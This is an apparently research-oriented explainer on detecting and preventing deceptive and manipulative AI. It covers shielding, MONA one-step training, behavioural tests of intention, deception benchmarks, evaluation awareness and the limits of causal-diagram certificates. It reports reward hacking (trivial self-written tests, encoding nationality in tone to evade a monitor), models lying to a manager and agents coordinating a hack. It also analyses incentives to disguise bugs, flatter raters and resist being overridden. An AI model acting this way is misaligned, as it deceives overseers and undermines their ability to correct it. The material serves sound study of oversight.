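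The shielding algorithm starts from a reference policy that the designer knows to be safe. As the signaller plays, the algorithm repeatedly calculates the best policy and tests it for deception in every setting of the game, judging intention against the current reference policy. The policy fails if the three conditions for deception hold in any setting. Otherwise, it becomes the new reference.

| Method | War game | Number game |
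|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Honest, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Shielding does better because it distinguishes true reports from false ones, whereas the path-specific method treats all influence on the target alike. But the comparison is stronger evidence that the shield blocks deceptive policies than that it finds good honest ones. The published algorithm tests only the policy that looks best. If that policy is deceptive, the signaller keeps its reference policy, even if another honest policy would be better. Sahbane and colleagues say they do not know whether the method converges to good safe policies in general.

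They describe the work as a proof of concept. Each game has a single time step, and the target's policy is fixed, so the target never grows suspicious. The exhaustive test is feasible because the war game has only two settings and the number game has six. A model with thirty independent yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling the settings instead, but a sample can miss rare lies. If a policy deceives in one setting in a thousand, a thousand random checks will miss every such setting 37% of the time.

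The shield also has the weaknesses of the definition it applies. Suppose avoiding an attack in the war game were worth 1 to the signaller instead of 2. A weak signaller would then earn 1 whether it defended or retreated, so always defending would earn as much as honesty. Compared with an honest reference, a signaller that always defended would count as intending nothing, and the shield would allow the policy even though the target would be just as mistaken about weak signallers.

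Shielding does not remove the incentive to deceive either. In both games the signaller would still get more utility by deceiving, so it would have reason to deceive if the designer switched the shield off. A learning agent would also gain from any deceptive policy that the test missed.

### One step at a time: MONA

MONA, the one-step training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, cuts the paths that run through the future. The agent chooses the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

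$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which supplies all the foresight.

The path criterion explains which incentives this removes. Under ordinary training, a path runs from the action at step $i$ through each later state to a later reward:

$a_i$ → $s_i$ → $s_{i+1}$ → … → $r_j$

In MONA's diagram, the only utilities for action $a_i$ are the immediate reward and the approval at step $i$, and no later state or reward has a path to either. The paths $a_i$ → $s_i$ → $r^I_i$ and $a_i$ → $s_i$ → $r^A_i$ remain, so the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval.

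Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where an early action could corrupt a later evaluation. In each comparison, MONA and the baseline method used the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards influenced the training of earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The solution's score was mainly the share of those ten tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, its test used an already sorted list, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.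 Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than those trained the ordinary way, but did better on high-quality tests they had not seen.

The prompt used in this experiment limits how far the results generalise. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They think the instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

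The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application and received a penalty if a monitor found any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then decided on the loan from its summary alone, scoring 1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the recorded decision perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4.

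Under ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the recorded decisions, more negatively than Welsh ones, and to use that tone when making decisions. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

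The monitor seems to have had little effect on these results. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, yet the ordinary model still hid them in its tone. They suspect Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a four-by-four grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The episode ended once a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, whereas the MONA agent pushed in a single box. In a further test, an agent that initially always blocked the camera stopped doing so after MONA training.

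The researchers calculated the approval in this third environment from the ideal policy, which real overseers do not have. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, an agent that optimised only one step at a time often failed the task entirely. Planning somewhat further ahead restored performance, but agents that planned too far ahead blocked the camera again.

Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce stable collusion, but it did not, so they could not test whether MONA prevents it.

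The benefit also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan experiment, a separate, frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The summaries began to signal nationality through their tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. In the diagram, basing approval on outcomes restores a path from the action through its later consequences to the agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want overseers to approve actions they predict will be useful, without looking at how those actions turned out.

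This restriction limits what a MONA agent can learn. The researchers prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But the agent may miss good strategies that no overseer would have predicted. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people could not evaluate.

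An agent trained with MONA may still carry out a scheme of several steps. It may happen to take the first step because that step also looks good on its own, or it may have acquired aims from other training. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to game the reward within a single step. In the programming environment, for instance, a model could write a solution that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which may be hard with very capable systems.

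In Oberman's model, training of this kind would remove the incentive to cultivate reliance, which lowers immediate approval, but not the incentive to compliment the rater, which raises it.

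## Can intentions be read from the behaviour of trained systems?

An observer can test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. If a coding assistant stops disguising broken programs once approval is certain, it was disguising them to win approval. Ward and colleagues call this behavioural intention. Their subjective definition instead compares expected utilities in the agent's own model of the world. The behavioural definition avoids the difficult task of extracting that model and those utilities from a trained network.

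### The policy oracle and the equivalence theorem

Watching an agent in one environment reveals only one policy. To describe how the agent would adapt, Ward and colleagues use a policy oracle, $\Gamma$, a function that takes an intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow after it.

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model of the actual world and $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ the agent's usual policy. A contextual intervention holds some variables $\mathbf{Y}$, in chosen settings $W$, at the values they would have under $\pi$. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ if $\mathbf{Y}$ includes $O$, the settings chosen for $O$ include $e$, and

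$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}})$$

As before, no smaller choice of variables or settings may have this effect. The formula contains no utilities, and it needs no reference policy because the observer compares the agent's usual policy with whatever policy it switches to. But the agent must know about the guarantee before it chooses its policy, because an assistant that doesn't know approval is certain has no reason to change its policy.

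Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

1. The agent is robustly optimal, which means that it maximises expected utility after every intervention.
2. It chooses one policy over another only if the chosen policy has strictly higher expected utility.

For the first half of the proof, suppose a guarantee makes the agent switch from $\pi$ to another policy, $\hat{\pi}$. The guarantee doesn't change the utility of $\pi$, because $\pi$ already produces the guaranteed outcomes. Robust optimality rules out switching to an inferior policy, so with the guarantee $\hat{\pi}$ must achieve at least as much utility as $\pi$, which is the inequality in the subjective definition.

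For the second half, suppose this inequality holds. If $\hat{\pi}$ earns strictly more than $\pi$ after the guarantee, an optimal agent must abandon $\pi$. If they earn the same, the agent abandons $\pi$ by the second assumption.

The coding assistant that repairs easy bugs and disguises hard ones shows why ties matter. It earns 0.94, while always repairing would earn 0.80. If an observer guarantees approval whenever the bug is hard and the overseer is hurried, always repairing also earns 0.94, so the two policies tie. Under the second assumption, the assistant then switches to always repairing, and the observer detects its intention to win approval for broken programs. Without that assumption, the assistant could keep disguising hard bugs without earning less, and the observer would miss the intention.

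Ties can also produce false positives. Suppose an assistant can open its reports with either of two greetings that earn the same reward. It might switch greetings after any change in its environment, even one that guarantees an outcome that never affected its reward. The published proof uses the second assumption only in its second half, but the theorem also needs it to rule out these false positives.

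The recommender is a more serious example, since addictive content and matching content both earn 1. A recommender that shows addictive content when the helpful policy would earn just as much violates the second assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the choice between the addictive and helpful policies, which is the comparison that matters most for manipulation.

Without robust optimality, both kinds of error are possible even when there are no ties. An assistant that disguises bugs out of habit may keep doing so after the guarantee, even though honest repairs would now earn it more reward. An easily confused assistant may switch to a worse policy when nothing relevant has changed.

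### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

The equivalence theorem links intentions in the agent's model to behaviour in the actual world, so the agent's model needs to be roughly correct. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large enough range of changes. An observer could reconstruct this model from the agent's policies.

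Suppose an agent bets on whether a program works and earns 1 for a correct bet. The program works with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent that, with probability $q$, someone will break the program before the test. An optimal agent bets on "working" until $q$ passes 0.375, where $0.8(1-q)$ falls below one half. The observer can use this switching point to calculate the original probability, $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. The general proof uses many such switching points, under different mixtures of interventions, to recover both the arrows of the diagram and its probabilities.

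The agent need not be perfect, because for small losses of utility, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the loss. If the betting agent sometimes earns up to 0.05 less than it could, it may switch slightly early or late, and the observer's estimate will be between about 0.76 and 0.84. Conversely, an agent with a roughly correct causal model can find roughly optimal policies after an intervention.

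Ward and colleagues cite this result to support their behavioural test, but it has two limits. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, which is often what an observer of a trained system wants to discover. Their theorems also apply only when the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. The bet meets this condition because it has no effect on the program, but human oversight does not, because the assistant's decision affects its reward through the overseer. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the second limit by extending the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Neither result establishes that any particular language model adapts well enough for the result to apply.

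### The demonstrations of 2024

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had reported that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level could miss it and run on to the end when the researchers put it somewhere else. This happened less often if the coin's position had varied more in training. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere.

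The agent trained on fixed coins and the agent trained on varied coins would look alike on the original levels, but they behave differently when a coin is directly in front of them. The agent trained on fixed coins still heads for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained on varied coins goes to the coin, so they conclude that it did.

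A full test would check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues consider this infeasible. They have therefore shown only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. Also, moving the coin closer only makes it easier to get, whereas a true guarantee would give the agent the coin whatever it did.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote the guaranteed outcome into the prompt and counted a change in the meaning of the reply as a change of policy.

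| Situation | Original reply | Change to the prompt | New reply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about taking aspirin | Get emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is already on its way | Take aspirin unless allergic | GPT-4 intended the user to seek help |
| GPT-4's goal is to make the user say "banana", and the user asks about breakfast | Hints at a long yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agrees and stops hinting | GPT-4 intended "banana" |
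| The same | The same | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting at a banana | GPT-4 did not intend "apple" |

In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to elicit "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". By the behavioural test, getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

The apple dialogue makes the banana result more convincing because it shows that GPT-4 didn't give up its goal whenever the user named a fruit. The ambulance dialogue has no such control. If an ambulance is on its way, help is coming, but this also suggests that the emergency is real, and either could change GPT-4's advice. The dialogues are also single exchanges, so they illustrate how the test works but don't measure its reliability.

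### A refusal that looked like an intention

One of the demonstrations went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user named the dangerous item and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the reply, so by the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to give the user that knowledge.

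Ward and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, the test is wrong because GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. Naming the item corrected GPT-4's model of the situation, and it then refused.

On the second reading, GPT-4 understood the text all along and translated it to be helpful, and the explicit mention of a dangerous subject made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If so, the test's result may be correct, and GPT-4 may have intended the user to learn the instructions.

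On either reading, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, because it changed either the information GPT-4 had or how it weighed its goals. Two further prompts could help isolate the cause. One would name the item without claiming that the user knew how to make it. The other would state that the user already knew everything in the text, without naming the item. If GPT-4 refused only when the prompt named the item, the guarantee would not explain the refusal.

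### When the guarantee is a sentence

A sentence can change a model's choice without giving it a good reason to change. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct. They analysed the 201 cases where the model had originally gone on to choose a different action from the one asserted. When the model had given its preferred action a probability below 0.7, the sentence always made it switch. At 0.95 or more, it still switched 62.5% of the time. Such a model might respond to any confident sentence, so an observer needs to compare the guarantee with a similar-sounding sentence that guarantees nothing.

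A model may also disregard an inserted sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) includes tests on a scenario in which a model considers blackmail. Sentences inserted from outside often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences sampled from the model's own reasoning had more effect. So if a guarantee doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not have intended the outcome, or it may not have treated the guarantee as real.

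Asking the model about its intentions doesn't avoid these problems. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude models in which researchers inserted an answer the model had not chosen. The model usually said the answer was an accident. But when they also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it said it had given the answer on purpose. Its reports seem to draw on some internal record of what it was about to say, but someone can tamper with that record.

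A model may also report a choice it never made. Shkolnikov told two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten options. The text before that question was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices. Their reports were therefore not evidence of an earlier choice. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% of their answer probability, which shows that they could retain a choice and report it.

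### What counts as a change of policy?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different replies may come from the same policy. Shkolnikov asked the two models factual questions about a record in the prompt. Some sampled answers were false even though the model had scored the true answer higher. Where the sampling method allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. An observer who compares one reply before a guarantee with one reply after it could therefore mistake chance for adaptation. Observers need to compare the probabilities of different replies, or many samples of them.

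Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use repeated sampling to find where a model's written reasoning turns towards deception. They tested four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception without asking for it:

- bluffing at cards;
- guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction;
- recommending investments on commission;
- selling a used car with hidden defects;
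- negotiating a job offer.

They collected honest and deceptive responses to the same situations, cut the reasoning off after selected sentences and generated 50 continuations from each cut. If $p_k$ is the share of deceptive continuations after sentence $k$, a deceptive "commitment juncture" is a sentence for which

$$p_k - p_{k-1} > 0.3$$

Between 16.0% and 58.2% of the deceptive responses had such a juncture, depending on the model. On average it came 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no detected juncture, so the decision to deceive may often not occur at a single sentence.

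In the behavioural test, the guarantee should therefore come before the reasoning starts, because one added late may arrive after the model has settled on a deceptive answer. The test also needs enough responses to detect the effect. If a guarantee reduced deception from 60% to 50%, comparing 50 responses with the guarantee to 50 without it would give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the effect.

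Merrill and Srivastava do not guarantee the outcomes their models might be pursuing, and they say that their labels track deceptive actions, not intent. In the maze, for example, any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake. But their situations would suit the test well. A researcher could tell the car seller that the buyer has already signed a binding contract, and see whether the seller becomes more open about the defects.

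They also changed the activity inside the models. In a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, they replaced the activity with activity from an honest continuation. They chose the heads using only the card game, but replacing activity in the same heads made deceptive sentences 31–77% less likely in the other four situations. This helps explain how the models produce deceptive sentences, but not what outcome, if any, the models are trying to achieve by producing them.

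### Measuring and changing what the recipient believes

Testing whether a model intends to mislead someone requires a measure of what that person believes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose "belief misalignment". Let $\phi$ be a list of facts, each coded 1 if true and 0 if false, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the listener's beliefs before and after $n$ statements. The measure is

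$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house has no garage and no garden, and a buyer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. After two statements from the seller, the buyer gives each a probability of 0.9. The total error has risen from 1.0 to 1.8, so belief misalignment is 0.4.

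In the experiments, language models played both the speaker and the listener, and another model estimated the listener's beliefs. On 60 dialogues that people had rated for deceptiveness, this measure correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.584 to 0.738 for the four older measures. When Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure as a penalty in training, the average score in a house-selling task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model.

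Belief misalignment does not depend on the speaker's reasons, so a seller whom the owner had misinformed about the garage and garden would also score 0.4. The measure could still help test for intention, because it gives the listener's beliefs a separate variable from the listener's decision. An observer could guarantee that the buyer will visit the house, then check whether belief misalignment falls. Abdulhai and colleagues instead vary the speaker's instructions, for example by telling it to deceive or to do as well as possible at the task.

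Shkolnikov comes closer to the behavioural test by changing what the recipient already knows. The models play a trading system that has used inside information and must report to a manager, Amy. They can admit or deny receiving it. The table shows how each change affected their preference for denial, in percentage points, measured before any random choice of words.

| Comparison | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
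| Amy does not already know, compared with when she does | +33 | +13 |
| The same, with positively framed questions only | +59 | +25 |
| The same, with negatively framed questions only | +8 | +1 |
| Adding a profit goal when denial protects the profits (positive framing) | +12 | +9 |
| Adding a profit goal when denial forfeits the profits (positive framing) | +3 | +4 |
| Spelling out the tactic of concealment, compared with giving only a goal and circumstances that favour it | +48 | +24 |

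The first row is evidence that the models conceal the information partly because concealment can keep Amy uninformed. The behavioural test would remove the report's effect on what she knows by guaranteeing that she stayed uninformed, whereas Shkolnikov removes it by making her informed. Making her informed also gives the models a new reason to be honest, which the behavioural test would avoid, because she would recognise a denial as false. The difference between the second and third rows shows how much the result depends on the wording of the question.

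A system pursuing the profit goal should become less willing to deny the information when denial forfeits the profits, but both models became slightly more willing. If they did not act optimally for the goal in their prompt, the equivalence theorem does not justify inferring that goal from their behaviour. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short.

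The last row concerns the source of the strategy. Shkolnikov argues that none of his experiments establishes that a deceptive objective belongs to the model, since it could come from the prompt or the training data. The behavioural definition doesn't depend on where an objective came from. GPT-4 counts as intending the user to say "banana" even though the prompt gave it that goal, so a model that deceives Amy in pursuit of an assigned goal could also do so intentionally.

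### Intentions that vary with the task

Finding an intention in one task may reveal little about what a model does in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) measured how often six models manipulated others in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain and how useful manipulation was. They judged manipulation by the models' behaviour and made no claims about their intentions.

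In the first five environments, the models were ranked by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The average correlation between environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in a sales task. So an observer who guaranteed an outcome in the sales task would learn about a model's reasons for what it says there, but could not assume that it debates for similar reasons.

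A bargaining game shows how the test could go wrong if a model doesn't respond to incentives. Two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the values they declare, which gives each a reason to exaggerate. The highest penalty for misstatement always exceeds the gain from exaggerating. Under that penalty, five of the models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed its behaviour. If it doesn't respond to a penalty, it may not respond to a guaranteed share of the tokens either. The observer would then find no intention, whatever had caused the exaggeration.

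Zaman and colleagues also conclude that incentives have little effect when a prompt states them without changing the payoffs. If so, a guarantee written into a prompt might also have less effect than one built into the task. But this conclusion rests on averages. In an email-sorting task, the average response to a stated incentive across six models was 0.079, below the threshold of 0.10 set in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had responses of about 0.2, while the other four models were below 0.05.

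### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, describes how test results can be wrong in either direction, because a model may behave well when it knows it is being tested, or badly when it realises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Models seem to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. But the paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator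 declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognised the tests.

In a causal diagram, an extra variable for "test or deployment" would have an information link to the agent's decision. Suppose the coding assistant repairs every bug honestly when it recognises a test and disguises hard bugs otherwise. During tests, it behaves honestly whether or not approval is guaranteed, so an observer finds no intention to win approval for broken programs, even though the assistant has that intention in deployment.

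The guarantee may alert the assistant that it is being tested, since overseers rarely promise approval in advance. An assistant that had been disguising hard bugs might then become honest because it had recognised the test, and the observer would wrongly attribute the change to the promised approval. Adding an equally unusual sentence to the comparison prompt would help separate these explanations, but it would not show how the assistant behaves when nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

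## Can a causal diagram certify that an agent will not manipulate its overseers?

A causal diagram can certify that an agent has no instrumental reason to influence its overseers, but only on conditions that someone has to check outside the diagram. The strongest certificate available is an argument with three premises:

1. The diagram is complete, so it shows every causal route between the agent's decision, the overseer and the agent's utility.
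2. No directed path runs from the decision through the overseer to the utility.
3. The agent optimises that utility.

It follows that the agent has no instrumental reason to influence the overseer.

Because the path criterion is sound, this inference holds whatever the functions and probabilities are.

### Is the diagram complete?

Modellers usually draw these diagrams from their own understanding of a system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes deriving them from experiments instead. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

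Their simplest example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% of the time if it chooses left. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will choose left.

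To represent this kind of adaptation, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a "mechanism", a second variable that describes how the first depends on its parents. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism of its position includes the chance of slipping. An experimenter who changes a mechanism in every trial gives the mouse a chance to adapt, as with the pre-policy interventions in the first section. The procedure then has three steps:

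1. Find the arrows. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. Separate ends from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. A variable is an end if the decision rule responds to its mechanism even when the variable has no further effects, and stops responding when the decision itself has no effects.
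3. Label the variables. The ends are utilities, and the variables whose rules respond to them are decisions. Decisions and utilities that these responses connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond optimally to every change, in every situation.
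- An agent breaks ties between equally good policies in a fixed order.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of an end.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way, and the agents can take account of the change.

The last assumption is hard to meet with a human overseer, because nobody can make a person judge programs by an arbitrary rule. The first assumption excludes some important kinds of oversight. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a robot has to infer the preferences of the human it helps, and both have the same utility. The procedure wrongly attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

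The first assumption also excludes an agent whose decision has no path to its own utility. Such an agent may still gain if someone else responds to its decision rule, but the procedure wrongly classifies its decision as a chance variable. The mostly honest coding assistant in an earlier section gained from this kind of response when its overseer learned its policy and stopped inspecting.

The procedure's labels also depend on the list of variables it starts from. If the developer leaves the reward out of the coding diagram, the procedure labels the overseer's feedback as the assistant's utility. If the developer leaves out the overseer, the path through the overseer becomes a direct arrow from decision to reward, and the diagram no longer shows that a person is involved.

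Developers may also omit a channel because they do not know that the agent can use it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident that July in which OpenAI agents under evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

### A correct diagram and a wrong conclusion

A causal diagram can mislead even when all the arrows between its ordinary variables are correct. Kenton and colleagues show this with a recommender design from *Agent Incentives*. A recommender rewarded for clicks could earn more by making users' opinions more extreme, because extreme opinions are easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. No path then runs from the recommended content through the user's changed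 opinions to the reward, and the paper judged the design safe.

Whether the recommender is safe depends on where its click predictions come from. Developers commonly fit the prediction model to records of past clicks, which already reflect how content changes people's opinions. If people had responded differently, the model would make different predictions, and training would produce a different recommender. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence of the recommender's policy on how content influences people as goal-directed influence. They note that the original design may have assumed another way of making the predictions, like the path-specific method from an earlier section. The two versions have the same diagram and differ only in their mechanisms.

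The same thing can happen to the rater who enjoys compliments. Suppose the developer stops basing the reward on her ratings and uses a reward model fitted to her past ratings. The diagram becomes

D → M → H, with Q → H, D → U and Q → U

where U is now the reward model's score. No path leads from a compliment (D) through her mood (M) to the score. But her past ratings show that weak answers win approval 40% of the time with a compliment and never without one. The reward model therefore gives an average score of 0.82 to answers with compliments and 0.70 to plain ones, the same as when she rated the answers herself. If compliments had never affected her, both averages would be 0.70.

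The path criterion is right about this case in the sense that the assistant gains nothing from the rater's present mood. Once the developer has fixed the reward model, a compliment raises the score whether or not it still works on her. But the assistant gives the same compliments as one that gains by influencing her, and they affect her in the same way if she reads them.

Kenton and colleagues say that this kind of example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They propose trusting the analysis only if no mechanism, apart from the agents' decision rules, depends on another mechanism. This is often a reasonable assumption about physical processes. But a reward model fitted to human ratings violates it by design, so the condition excludes the standard way of training assistants from human feedback. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work might extend the analysis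 to dependent mechanisms.

The choice of which parts of a system to treat as agents causes a similar problem. In 2019, Paul Christiano used the actor-critic system from an earlier section, in which a critic scores an actor's choices, to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. In an apparently reasonable diagram where the actor is not an agent, there is no incentive under the path criterion to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole is trying to influence both.

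Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure would have prevented the mistake, because it identifies two agents and the criterion applies only to diagrams with one. They also give a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as a single agent, in which the criterion finds both incentives. So a developer who describes the parts of a system in more detail could get a false certificate if the description misses how the parts adapt to one another.

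### Can oversight be useful without creating a path?

On a path through the overseer, the agent's decision affects what the overseer does, which in turn affects the agent's utility. A developer can satisfy the second premise by removing either link, but overseers usually need both. They can't evaluate the agent's work unless their judgement depends on it, and they can't use that judgement to reward good work unless it affects the agent's utility.

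The developer can keep the overseer's judgement out of the reward and still use that judgement for other purposes, such as deciding whether to release a program. The certificate then holds only as long as those decisions do not affect the agent's utility, for instance by changing its later tasks or its access to tools.

An overseer who can stop an agent can lie on a path to its utility even without supplying its reward. The coffee robot, for example, earns nothing if someone switches it off before it delivers the coffee. Clark argues that the same holds for almost any goal that an agent treats as settled, meaning that it sees no value in having its goal or its mistakes corrected. Such an agent expects to achieve less of its goal if it might be overridden, so it has an incentive to make an override less likely if it can easily do so.

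Caring about people does not necessarily remove this incentive. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of a million equally well-off people, ten of whom can override it. Even if manipulation reduced those ten people's welfare to zero, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000. If an override would defeat the goal entirely, the expected gain from removing a 1% chance of one would be about a thousand times as large as that loss. The calculation assumes, as Clark does, that only the manipulated overseers suffer. The incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its own goal, because it may learn something useful from an override. The causal path through the overseer would still exist, but the agent would have a reason to keep the overseer's judgement intact.

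The criterion cannot separate honest persuasion from manipulation, because useful oversight normally creates a path. Suppose an overseer never approves broken programs, and approves 60% of working programs that come without an explanation but 90% when the assistant truthfully explains how they work. If four in five programs work, explaining raises the assistant's expected reward from 0.48 to 0.72. This gain of 0.24 is larger than the 0.14 that the original coding assistant gained by disguising hard bugs, so a developer could not use the size of the incentive to determine which assistant to worry about.

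The diagram could distinguish the two routes by giving the overseer's false impressions their own variable, as in an earlier section, but the path through that variable would remain until the developer changed the training objective. MONA gives only a partial certificate because the overseer's current approval is still on a path to the reward.

### Whose utility does the agent optimise?

The third premise mentions an agent and a utility, and both are easy to misidentify in a trained system. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not change if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues usually count the reinforcement learning process as the agent, not the policy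 it produces, because after training that policy generally doesn't adapt to changes in what its actions do.

A diagram whose utility is the training reward describes what training selects for. If no path from the agent's decisions to that reward runs through the overseer, training does not favour a policy for influencing the overseer. But the diagram does not establish what a policy is trying to achieve after training, which can differ from what the designers rewarded, as CoinRun agents show.

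Suppose the overseer releases approved programs. Developers reward the coding assistant only for passing independent tests, but it acquires the goal of getting its programs released. The table compares two policies using the probabilities from the first section.

| Policy | Average training reward | Programs released |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0.80 | 80% |
| Repair easy bugs, disguise hard ones | 0.80 | 94% |

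The training diagram has no path through the overseer, so the certificate is correct about the training reward. But in a diagram of the assistant's own goal, the path from its decision to the release of its programs runs through the overseer. The assistant therefore has an instrumental reason to disguise hard bugs, and training does not discourage this because the assistant earns the same reward whether or not it disguises them.

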